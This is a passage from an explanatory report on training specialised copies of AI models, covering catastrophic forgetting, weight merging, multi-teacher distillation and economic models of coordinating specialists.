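The science specialist's collapse on screen tasks is an example of forgetting, and researchers disagree about how much forgetting is avoidable. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on one task and tested them on others. Supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning taught the new task with little loss elsewhere. The team attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself. The model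 was already likely to produce such answers, so learning from them changes it less than imitating someone else's.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the trained one, and x is a question from the new task τ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible answers differ, and the formula averages this over the task's questions. This average explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct answers would change the model least. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting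 than reinforcement learning. On this account, reinforcement learning reduces forgetting because it tends to find a solution close to the base model, and a developer could get the same benefit by choosing training examples that change the model little.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting came from overly aggressive training. Developers usually choose the settings that give the best score on the new task, even when gentler settings do nearly as well. In one test of tool use, a model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on older ones. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the experiment where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on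 the new task, with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate without getting the same gains, but they tested fewer combinations of settings.

On-policy training kept an advantage over supervised fine-tuning on the hardest task, questions from the American bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared gains with losses on older abilities limited to 3 points. Supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points, while an on-policy method, in which a version of the model that has seen the right answer corrects the model's own attempts, gained 18.5.

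Two smaller results complicate the explanation. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model almost equally far by a different measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance under one and 95% under the other. Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting in that study, but it raised a mathematics score only from 44.8% to 47.2%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the difference in forgetting to the source of the training examples. A Qwen model that learned from a larger Qwen model forgot less than a Gemma model that learned from the same teacher.

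Developers can therefore avoid a lot of forgetting, but they have to test for it. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training statistics and found none. Testing three older abilities usually led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine. The losses were mostly in tasks where the model has to write a full answer, such as programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell much less, so some of the apparently lost knowledge may still be in the weights.

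Forgetting may not matter much if the specialists stay separate. The science specialist can be very bad at using screens as long as it isn't given tasks that involve them. The loss becomes a problem when a task needs both skills, or when the developer wants to combine the specialists in one model.

### When a general model does as well

A specialist that beats its own base model may still do no better than a general model with good reference material. *MedMeta* (2026) tested this with Gemma, a general model from Google, and MedGemma, its medical variant. Both wrote conclusions for reviews that combine several medical studies. AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher when the models had to rely on memory, but there was no significant difference when they had source material to read. The medical training had given MedGemma knowledge that Gemma could get by reading.

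Some specialised models do worse than general ones even in their own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version, and was more overconfident about it. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%. Those models also differed in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation itself.

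A model's size probably matters a great deal. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a general scientific model with about a trillion weights, whose developers trained it on the same biological information as an earlier specialist, along with much other data. On predicting how brightly proteins glow, the large model scored 78.1 and the specialist 2.6. On classifying enzymes, the scores were 72.7 and 19.8. Despite its breadth, the large model used the biological information far better, although the developers had rewritten it in more fluent language, which may also have helped.

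A small specialist can still beat a much larger generalist that lacks such training. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights that learned from about 20,000 verified facts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. On questions that require linking three to five facts, it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 points, and its lead grew with the number of links. Gemini had no specialist training, and the developers expect that similar training would also improve a model of Gemini's size.

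### Variants that laboratories merged or kept

The leading laboratories have made specialised variants of their own models and later built the skills of several into their general models. In March 2026, OpenAI added the programming skills of GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4. The new general model scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, compared with 56.8% for the specialist. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests the use of typed computer commands, it scored 75.1%, compared with the specialist's 77.3%. On professional tasks from 44 occupations, it did at least as well as human experts in 83.0% of comparisons, up from 70.9%. GPT-5.4 was also a newer model, so these scores do not isolate the effect of combining the skills, but its users lost very little programming performance.

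The French AI company Mistral did something similar in the same month. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) presents one model that replaces separate models for reasoning, images and programming, so users no longer have to choose between them.

OpenAI has kept its life-sciences variant, GPT-Rosalind, separate. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (OpenAI, 2026) compares a version released in June with GPT-5.5, the general model it was made from. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% to GPT-5.5's 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% to 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% to 55.8% in help with laboratory work. It also used fewer tokens, including 31% fewer in genomics.

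Besides these modest gains, controlling access is probably another reason for a separate model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-Rosalind to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 may refuse, and vets the organisations that use it. The variant is about as good as GPT-5.5 outside biology, so OpenAI could presumably have put the extra skill into the general model, but then everyone would have had access to it. GPT-Rosalind did worse on virology questions than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing on its answers. For subjects outside a specialist's training, giving a general model longer to think can work better.

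The separate line continued in October with OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The general models are also starting to do specialist work. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general GPT-6 models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Goldfeder and colleagues had used proteins as their main example of work for a dedicated system.

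### When a specialised copy is worth making

Whether a specialised copy is worth training depends largely on how often it will do the job. At GPT-5.4's launch price of $2.50 per million input tokens, 10,000 tokens of instructions cost 2.5 cents per request, or a quarter of a cent if the server has saved them from an earlier request. Over a million requests, that comes to between $2,500 and $25,000, so a developer could save money by replacing the instructions with a cheaper adapter. Over a thousand requests, the instructions would cost at most $25, which is why Patel's biologist would not train a model for every small task in her laboratory.

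Training also makes sense when the base model is weak at the job, the skill is hard to write down, and the developer has good examples or a reliable grader. These conditions roughly held for finding items on a screen, where Chang and colleagues gained 28 points. If the base model is already strong, as GPT-5.5 was in biology, a specialist may gain only a few points, although those can be valuable in drug research. If the model lacks factual knowledge, giving it documents is usually the first thing to try. An adapter is the natural next step, since it takes little storage and is easy to remove. Full fine-tuning is worth the extra resources mainly when there is too much to learn for an adapter to hold.

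The advantage may not last, because the next general model can overtake the specialist. The developer then has to specialise a copy of the new model, which is easiest if she has kept the examples and the grader.

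## Can what the specialists learn be put back into one model?

A developer can combine the skills of all her specialists in one model by merging their weights arithmetically or by training a single model to imitate them. Either method can recover most of what the specialists gained in their own subjects, but both can also fail badly. Composed tasks, which need two of the skills at once, have been harder.

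### Combining the weights

Specialists made from the same base model have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a developer can average them one by one. Suppose that a certain weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a medical specialist and 0.50 in a Swahili specialist. The average is 0.53, so the merged model gets only half of the medical specialist's change. With ten specialists, it would get a tenth. Task arithmetic avoids this dilution by adding up the changes instead of averaging the weights:

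$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{d} \alpha_d\,(\phi_d - \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, φ_d for the weights of the specialist in domain d, and α_d for how much of that specialist's change the developer adds. If every α is 1, the merged weight in the example is 0.56, which includes the full medical change.

The specialists' changes can interfere with each other when both have changed the same weight. If one raised it by 0.06 and the other lowered it by 0.06, the changes cancel. The merged model also applies the Swahili change to medical questions in English, where it cannot help and may interfere. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, reduced this interference without any training. They recorded the inputs that each layer of a mathematics specialist receives while the specialist reads its own answers, and did the same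 for a programming specialist. They then solved for the merged weights that come closest to reproducing each specialist's outputs on that specialist's own inputs. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution.

The merged model, with 7 billion weights, averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks. The base model averaged 31.6%, the mathematics specialist 59.8% and the programming specialist 53.6%. Using each specialist only in its own subject would give 62.8%, so the merged model kept about 94% of the possible gain over the base model. Conditions were favourable because the reinforcement learning that produced both specialists had barely changed their weights, typically by about one step of the 16-bit format that stores them.

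Merging is often less successful. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several methods on four model families, with twelve fine-tuned variants of each base model. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model that beat the base model and every variant merged into it. More elaborate methods, including some designed to prevent interference, gave no such gain.

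Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that some combinations of specialists lost a great deal of skill under every merging method tested. The loss was closely related to how differently the specialists represented information internally, but hardly related to how much their weight changes conflicted, so a developer can't rule it out by comparing the weights.

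*Will it Merge?* (2026) found that variants lose more in merging on tasks that the base model did badly than on tasks it did well, and specialists are most worth having for the tasks it did badly. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the same pair of models can merge well with one method and fail with another. In practice, the developer has to merge the specialists and test the result.

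### Learning from several teachers

The alternative is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. To combine a medical specialist and a Swahili specialist, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. She makes a copy of the base model to serve as the student, and keeps the specialists' weights fixed.
2. She gives the student a medical question, and the student writes an answer.
3. The medical specialist reads the answer once. At every position, it computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
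4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's.
5. She repeats this with many questions from both domains, using the Swahili specialist whenever the task is a translation.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

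There are N specialists, and wᵢ is the importance of the i-th. The question x comes from that specialist's domain Dᵢ, and y is the answer that the student π_θ writes. At each token t, the KL divergence compares the student's probabilities with those of the specialist πᵢ, given the answer so far. Suppose only two words are possible. If the student gives them 60% and 40% while the specialist gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

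Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain why the student has to write the answers it trains on. If it studied only the specialist's answers, it would never see how to continue after a mistake of its own, so one error would lead to more. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. The student also gets feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole answer.

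After a bad enough mistake, the specialist may recommend a poor continuation because the situation is unfamiliar to it too. Distillation can also pass on traits that the developer did not want, a problem covered in "Do specialised copies keep the original's goals?"

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) used this method to build DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. After training specialists for its previous model, DeepSeek had used a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with multi-teacher distillation. It trained specialists in domains such as mathematics, programming, using tools and following instructions, as well as specialists that think for different lengths of time. More than ten of them then taught a single student.

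Many developers save computation by comparing probabilities only for the word the student wrote. DeepSeek compares them for the whole vocabulary, because single-word comparison made training noisy and often unstable. According to Song and Zheng's survey, single-word comparison can also make a bad word less likely without showing the student which word would have been better.

DeepSeek writes that its method largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with weight merging or mixed reinforcement learning. Smaller experiments, in which researchers combined the same specialists in several ways, had more mixed results.

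### Three specialists in a small model

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) built a small pipeline to find out what limits multi-teacher distillation. They used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, and three domains: competition mathematics, programming, and following precise instructions. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of all three, then used reinforcement learning to make three specialists from the fine-tuned model. Finally, they tried several ways of getting all three skills into one model.

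| Model | Maths | Programming | Instructions | Average | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |
| Weight averaging | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 | 32.9% |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
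| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Corrected multi-teacher distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

The recovery rate is the share of the specialists' gain over the starting model that the combined model keeps. For the last row it is (31.24 − 25.67) / (32.35 − 25.67), or 83.4%. Plain distillation kept just over a third of the gain. Adding up the weight changes kept twice as much, and the combined model beat the specialist on programming.

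The problem was learning from several teachers at once, not imitation itself. When Gao and colleagues trained three separate students, each with one teacher, the students averaged 31.55 and recovered 88% of the gain. A single student that learned from all three teachers scored 28.05. Its largest gap was in instruction following, where it scored 6.16 points below the student trained only on that skill. In mathematics, the gap was 1.89 points.

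One possible explanation was that the teachers contradicted one another. To test this, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score the same answers. The most and least favourable teachers differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving the most disputed tokens out of training made the student slightly worse, so conflict between the teachers was probably not the main cause.

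The main cause was the length of the answers. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts, and the other two domains 39.8% each. But an answer in mathematics or programming ran to about 10,500 tokens, compared with 409 for instruction following. Every token counted equally in training, so the domains' shares of the training signal were roughly in proportion to

- instruction following: 0.203 × 409 ≈ 83
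- mathematics and programming together: 2 × 0.398 × 10,500 ≈ 8,360

Instruction following therefore provided only 0.99% of the training signal. The developer could raise that share to a third by using about 34 times as many instruction-following prompts, but that would leave little room in each batch for the other subjects.

Gao and colleagues instead gave each instruction-following token about 48 times the weight of a token from the other domains, so that each domain supplied a third of the signal. This added 1.17 points, almost all of them in instruction following. They then shifted training towards whichever domain still had the largest gap between student and teacher, which added another 0.72 points. When they did the reverse and gave more training to domains with small gaps, training collapsed after 74 steps. The third correction, which added 0.81 points, was to recompute the student's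 probabilities after each update, because several updates used the same batch of answers and the student changed between them.

The corrections helped a little less than it appears from the table, because Gao and colleagues also switched to larger batches of answers. The larger batches alone raised plain distillation to 29.28. With equal batch sizes, the corrections added about 2 points instead of 3.2.

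Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, tested the same specialists and got a different ranking. The separate specialists scored 31.10, plain distillation 31.36, the corrected version 31.39 and task arithmetic 31.48. Here the corrections made almost no difference, and every combined model did slightly better than the separate specialists. The same specialists scored 1.25 points higher in the first study (32.35), so a difference of less than a point between two methods means little. Task arithmetic did well in both studies.

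Yang, Wang and colleagues got their best score, 32.22, by merging the specialists and then distilling from them. They also taught the student less in domains where it already solved as many problems as the specialist. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, such a student would still get a lot of correction if it worded its solutions differently from the specialist.

### Specialists that have moved far from the base model

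These specialists had stayed close to their starting model, as usually happens with reinforcement learning alone. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, tried a harder case in *Branch and Consolidate*. They made six specialists from a model with 35 billion weights that can also read images and video, training each by large-scale fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. The specialists covered instruction following, perception, general reasoning, domain-specific reasoning, understanding business material, and business tasks that require tools.

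| Model | Average score | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Six separate specialists | 73.67 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| Best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Gao and colleagues' token balancing | 72.57 | 69.2% |
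| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |

The best weight merge kept less than half of the gain. To see why, Liang and colleagues gradually moved the starting model's weights towards each specialist's, testing the model along the way. Most of the improvement in business understanding came early, so a merged model that had moved only part of the way still got it. General reasoning and performance on business tasks with tools improved little, or got worse, until the weights had almost reached the specialist's. On these two skills, the averaged model did worse than the starting model.

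Distance also makes distillation harder. Liang and colleagues measured this distance by counting how many of the student's 32 most likely next tokens were also among the specialist's 32 most likely. The overlap was 85.5% for perception but only 68.8% for general reasoning. When the overlap is low, the student rarely writes anything like what the specialist would have written, so it can learn less from the specialist's corrections.

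Their recipe starts by averaging the original model with all six specialists. The averaged model is not good enough to use, but its overlap with every specialist is 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than the original model's, which makes it a better student. The specialists then teach it, mainly on questions that they can answer and the original model could not. Each specialist has equal weight in training, however long its answers are. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as a seventh teacher to keep the student from drifting too far from its starting point.

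All of these steps mattered. Before a final touch-up, the recipe recovered 91.3% of the gain. Starting from the original model instead of the average reduced this to 71.4%, and choosing questions at random reduced it to 77.4%. Removing the frozen teacher and letting long answers dominate each reduced it to 60.8%. General reasoning still lagged, so Liang and colleagues averaged its specialist into the student once more and trained briefly, which raised the total to 97.0%. The combining took 585 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on their 32 GPUs, not counting the compute used to make the specialists.

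The recovery rate sounds more dramatic than the scores because the specialists averaged only 3.57 points above the starting model. The student ended a tenth of a point behind the specialists. Four of the six skills were measured only on the company's own tests. But the recipe did about as well on a smaller public model with five specialists, recovering 97.5%.

Merging and distillation therefore work better together than separately. Chang and colleagues likewise merge their five specialists, which had also followed different training paths, and then use the specialists as teachers. The result suggests that Patel's "mega-Sundar" should reabsorb its specialists before they have changed much.

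### Can the student beat its teachers?

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the combined model scored 62.90 on perception, compared with 61.63 for the perception specialist. Park, Bae and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026). They trained four specialists, each on one type of logic or number puzzle, and used them to teach a single student model. The specialists averaged 44.65 on their own puzzles, while the student averaged 58.77 across the four types and beat the corresponding specialist on each.

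Their student did not simply imitate. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers, and the specialists only influenced the direction of each update. At each token, Park and colleagues compared a specialist with its own earlier self, from before its reinforcement learning. The difference gives a direction d, which represents what the specialist had learned to prefer. If g is the update that the student's own reward calls for, training uses

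$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

with λ set to 0.5. The part of the update that lies along the specialist's direction becomes 1.5 times as large, and the rest stays the same. This also applies when the reward pushes the student away from the specialist's preference, although Park and colleagues phase that in gradually. The student can therefore learn quickly from a specialist early on and later depart from it.

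The student had 8 billion weights and each specialist had 4 billion, so the specialists were not copies of the student. With ordinary multi-teacher distillation, the same student scored 43.10, slightly below the specialists. With reinforcement learning on all four puzzles and no teachers, it scored 47.68. Size and direct practice account for some of the student's lead, but the specialists' guidance added another 11 points.

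This could make specialising cheaper, because a developer could train many small specialists and put their skills into a larger model, which has more room for all of them. But the method needs a program that can check answers, so it suits puzzles, mathematics and programming better than writing medical leaflets.

### Harder problems and composed tasks

A student can match its teachers on the kinds of task it trained on and still do badly elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with composed tasks and mathematics problems harder than the training problems.

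For the harder problems, the researchers made specialists from Qwen3-8B itself, using reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics questions. Student models that learned from one specialist reached 97% of its score on the easier tests. On competition problems, however, they scored 8.56 points below the original model. The specialists scored 11.43 points below it, so the students had inherited part of their teachers' loss of skill. Students that learned from two or three specialists at once scored 11.18 points below the original.

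Wang and colleagues solved this problem with better teaching material. They first replaced the specialists as teachers with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that is good at competition problems. That reduced the loss but did not remove it, because the training questions were still easy. They then made a tenth of the training data more varied, and the student beat the original model on all five tests. On one set of competition problems, the student scored 100% and its teacher 95%.

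In another experiment, they kept a specialist as the teacher but added programming questions taught by the original model. The student's score on a hard mathematics test rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's score, while its score on easy problems fell by only 0.18 points. The frozen teacher in Liang and colleagues' recipe serves a similar purpose. Forgetting on harder problems therefore seems avoidable if the developer includes enough varied material.

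Wang and colleagues trained a student model on two skills separately and then tested it on tasks that needed both. The results on these tasks are the strongest evidence that what specialists learn can't easily be recombined.

| Skills trained separately | Composed task | Base model | Combined student | Best teacher | Student's score on the separate skills, relative to its teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
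| Programming and tool use | Repairing real software | 6.63 | 8.05 | 9.84 | 96.6% |
| Mathematics and long documents | Mathematics in long documents, average of two tests | 53.1 | 55.2 | about 73 | 96.0% |
| Programming and long documents | Questions about large bodies of code | 44.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 95.5% |

The students came within 5% of their teachers on the separate skills but were 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the composed tasks. Mixed reinforcement learning had a similar average gap of 26%, so the problem does not seem specific to distillation.

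The teachers in these composed-task tests were outside models, not specialised copies of the student. They had 30 to 32 billion weights, about four times as many as the student, and broad training of their own. Some of the gap probably reflects the teachers' larger size. If the teachers had been specialised copies of Qwen3-8B, each with only one of the skills, the best teacher would have scored much lower. These results therefore don't show that a model loses 18% to 24% of its ability when the skills of its specialised copies are put back into it.

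The comparison with the base model avoids this difficulty, but it is still discouraging. The student trained on mathematics and long documents improved from 40.5 to 56.2 on a general test of long documents and from 83.4 to 95.5 on school mathematics. On the two composed tests, its score rose by about 5 points on one and fell by about 1 on the other. The student trained on programming and long documents improved at both skills but not at reading large bodies of code. It scored 44 on that task, while students trained on only one of the two skills scored 42 and 40. All the scores on this test are multiples of two, so it probably has only about 50 questions, and a two-point difference would be a single answer.

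A toy experiment by the same team suggests that practice may be what is missing. They taught a very small network two arithmetic operations separately, then tested whether it could do one after the other. The network reached 100% when trained directly on the combined operations, so it had enough capacity. It stayed at about 80% to 90% with multi-teacher distillation on the separate operations. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of the separate operations eventually did better than distillation, though it had done slightly worse in the language model experiments.

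In the final stage of training, a developer can have the model practice tasks that combine specialties, but only combinations she thinks of in advance. For example, she could ask for medical leaflets in Swahili and correct an ambiguous word for a symptom, but she couldn't write exercises on a connection between economics and physics that nobody has noticed yet.

### What one model gets back

The evidence that a single model can take back what its copies learn is limited to a handful of skills with good tests. For those skills, a model of the same size can keep nearly all of the specialists' gains. If the specialists have changed little, adding up their weights may be enough. If they have changed a lot, the developer also needs distillation and training questions chosen for what the single model still lacks.

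The combined model keeps its older abilities and its performance on harder problems only if the training covers them. It does not reliably learn to combine the new skills on its own, although more practice or a larger model may help. It is also unclear how many skills one model can absorb this way. DeepSeek's student had more than ten teachers, while Patel's argument requires a model that can learn from every job in the economy. Until merging works at that scale, a developer who wants that many skills will have to keep many of the specialists separate and have them work together.

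## What do bodies and human institutions pay to coordinate specialists?

Patel's firm partly resembles an animal's body, which also grows by copying one original and specialising the copies. But a body cannot put what the specialists learn back into the original. Human institutions can do some of this through teaching and writing, though this takes a great deal of time and effort. Part of that effort comes from the limits of human minds and lifetimes, so copies of an AI could avoid it. The rest comes from dividing the work in the first place.

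### Cells and insect colonies

A human body begins as one fertilised egg, which divides into tens of trillions of cells. Nearly all of them carry the same genome, and they specialise by switching on different parts of it. Liver cells break down poisons and cells in the retina respond to light, so the body can do many things that no single cell can. Some tradeoffs remain because the same cell needs two abilities. A garter snake's muscle cells, for example, need to both resist poison and contract quickly.

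Honeybee colonies specialise in a similar way. A female larva can become a queen or a worker, depending on how the workers feed her. Most workers begin by cleaning and nursing and later go out to forage. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1994) note that small colonies divide jobs by age less, and that the division of labour also depends on how hard it is to communicate where the food is.

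Shared genes make such cooperation possible. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours a costly act of help if

$$r\,b > c$$

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For two cells in one body, r is 1, so a skin cell that dies to protect the body loses nothing in genetic terms as long as b is greater than c. Honeybee workers are less closely related. Full sisters have an r of 0.75, but a queen mates with many males, so most of her daughters are half-sisters, with an r of 0.25. Workers sometimes lay eggs of their own, and other workers eat most of these eggs, so even a bee colony spends some effort policing its members.

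Cancer can break the arrangement even though r starts at 1. Cell division can introduce copying errors, and if these make a cell divide faster, its descendants can outgrow their neighbours, even though they may eventually kill the body and themselves. Bodies guard against this by repairing DNA, making damaged cells destroy themselves, and killing abnormal cells with the immune system. An AI's weights are easier to copy faithfully, because a computer can check that two files match exactly, but specialising a copy deliberately changes its weights. "Do specialised copies keep the original's goals?" covers whether the copies' aims change too.

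A developer can merge what an AI's copies learned by training the original model on it, but nature has no equivalent step. A liver cell that adapts to a poison does not update the genome in other cells. A bee that finds a rich meadow can direct her sisters to it with a dance, but the discovery does not change the genes in the colony's eggs. The immune system comes closest. When B cells, which make antibodies, meet an infection, they mutate their antibody genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply. Some of their descendants survive for years as a memory of the infection. But the new genes stay in that line of cells, and children do not inherit them. The inherited genome improves only through selection among whole organisms over many generations.

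### The burden of knowledge

People can pass on what they learn, but every new person has to learn it from the beginning. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) argues that this learning becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. An inventor has to reach the frontier of a field before she can add to it, and each invention moves the frontier further away. She can train for longer or choose a narrower field, but if she chooses a narrower field, she will need colleagues who know the rest.

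The microprocessor is one of Jones's examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, but a third engineer, Federico Faggin, did.

Jones looked for the same pattern in American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also became less likely to switch fields between patents, by about 6% per decade. Cheaper travel and communication could also have made teams larger, but would not explain why inventors started later.

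Jones estimated how much knowledge each field requires by counting the earlier patents that each new patent builds on, directly or indirectly. Inventors in fields that needed more knowledge worked in larger teams and specialised more. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet inventors in all these fields made their first invention at nearly the same age, typically 29. Jones's explanation is that few people would accept many more years of training for the same expected income, so in fields that need more knowledge they learn a smaller part of the subject. The ages come from about 56,000 inventors whose birth dates Jones could find, and these inventors were not a random sample.

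### Why teams stop growing

Becker and Murphy think that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits how finely people divide their work before the size of the market does. Adam Smith thought market size was the main limit. A village, for example, has too few patients for a surgeon who operates only on hands. But Becker and Murphy point out that a large city has many psychiatrists and paediatricians with nearly the same skills, who would each specialise further if market size were what limited them.

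Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so if every paediatrician treated only one disease, families would have to visit several to get a diagnosis. Doctors do specialise in childhood cancer and liver disease, where there is enough to learn to justify the extra coordination. Becker and Murphy admit that their examples could have other explanations, since doctors who seem interchangeable may differ in quality or serve separate neighbourhoods.

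All the workers in their model start out identical, as AI copies do, and become different only by learning different tasks. Net output per person is

$$y = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}$$

Here n is the number of people in the team, A the level of technology, and H the general knowledge that everyone has, with γ setting how much that knowledge helps. The exponent θ measures how much people gain by dividing the work more finely. Coordination costs depend on λ, their general level, and β, how quickly they grow with the team. Since β is larger than θ, the costs eventually grow faster than the gains. The best team size is

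$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta \lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}$$

Suppose θ is 0.5, β is 1.5 and AH^γ is 3. The best team size is then 1/λ. The table compares a high coordination cost with one a hundredth as large.

| λ | Team size | Output per person before coordination | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 (best) | 9.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
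| 0.001 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.03 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 (best) | 94.9 | 31.6 | 63.2 |

In this model, when λ falls a hundredfold, the best team grows from ten members to 1,000 and each member produces ten times as much. Most of the gain comes from the extra specialisation that a larger team allows. If the team stays at ten, easier coordination raises net output by only about 50%. The team of 1,000 still uses a third of its gross output for coordination, the same share as the team of ten.

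In the model, workers gain from specialising because each has a fixed amount of time, and someone who covers fewer tasks can spend more of it learning each one. This limit applies much less to AI. A developer could train one AI system on all 1,000 tasks and copy it, so dividing the tasks among specialists would help only if learning some tasks interfered with others or the system lacked the capacity to learn them all well. Copying therefore probably lowers θ as well as λ. If θ were 0.1 instead of 0.5 and everything else matched the last row of the table, the best team would have 44 members instead of 1,000.

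### Passing hard problems upwards

A team of specialists also has to get each problem to someone who can solve it. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, analyses what happens when that person is hard to find. The natural solution is a hierarchy in which ordinary workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. The organisation then avoids training everyone for rare problems and using its experts on routine ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job in 1924 as working "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

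Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a simple version of this model. A worker can solve a share z of all problems, and each request for help takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers that one solver can support is

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

If workers can solve 80% of problems and each request for help takes a tenth of the solver's time, one solver can support 50 workers. If the solver can solve 95% of problems, the 51 people together solve 47.5 problems, compared with about 41 if they all worked alone. If AI workers that can solve 90% replace the human workers, the same solver can support 100 of them. But if the AI comes to know more than the solver, no firm in the model has a reason to employ that person as a solver.

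Firms in this model never use the same AI as both worker and solver, because the solver could solve only the problems the worker could already solve. A million copies of an excellent engineer therefore cannot form a knowledge hierarchy, although they can take on a million separate jobs. The copies need different training, documents or amounts of computing power to be useful advisers to each other.

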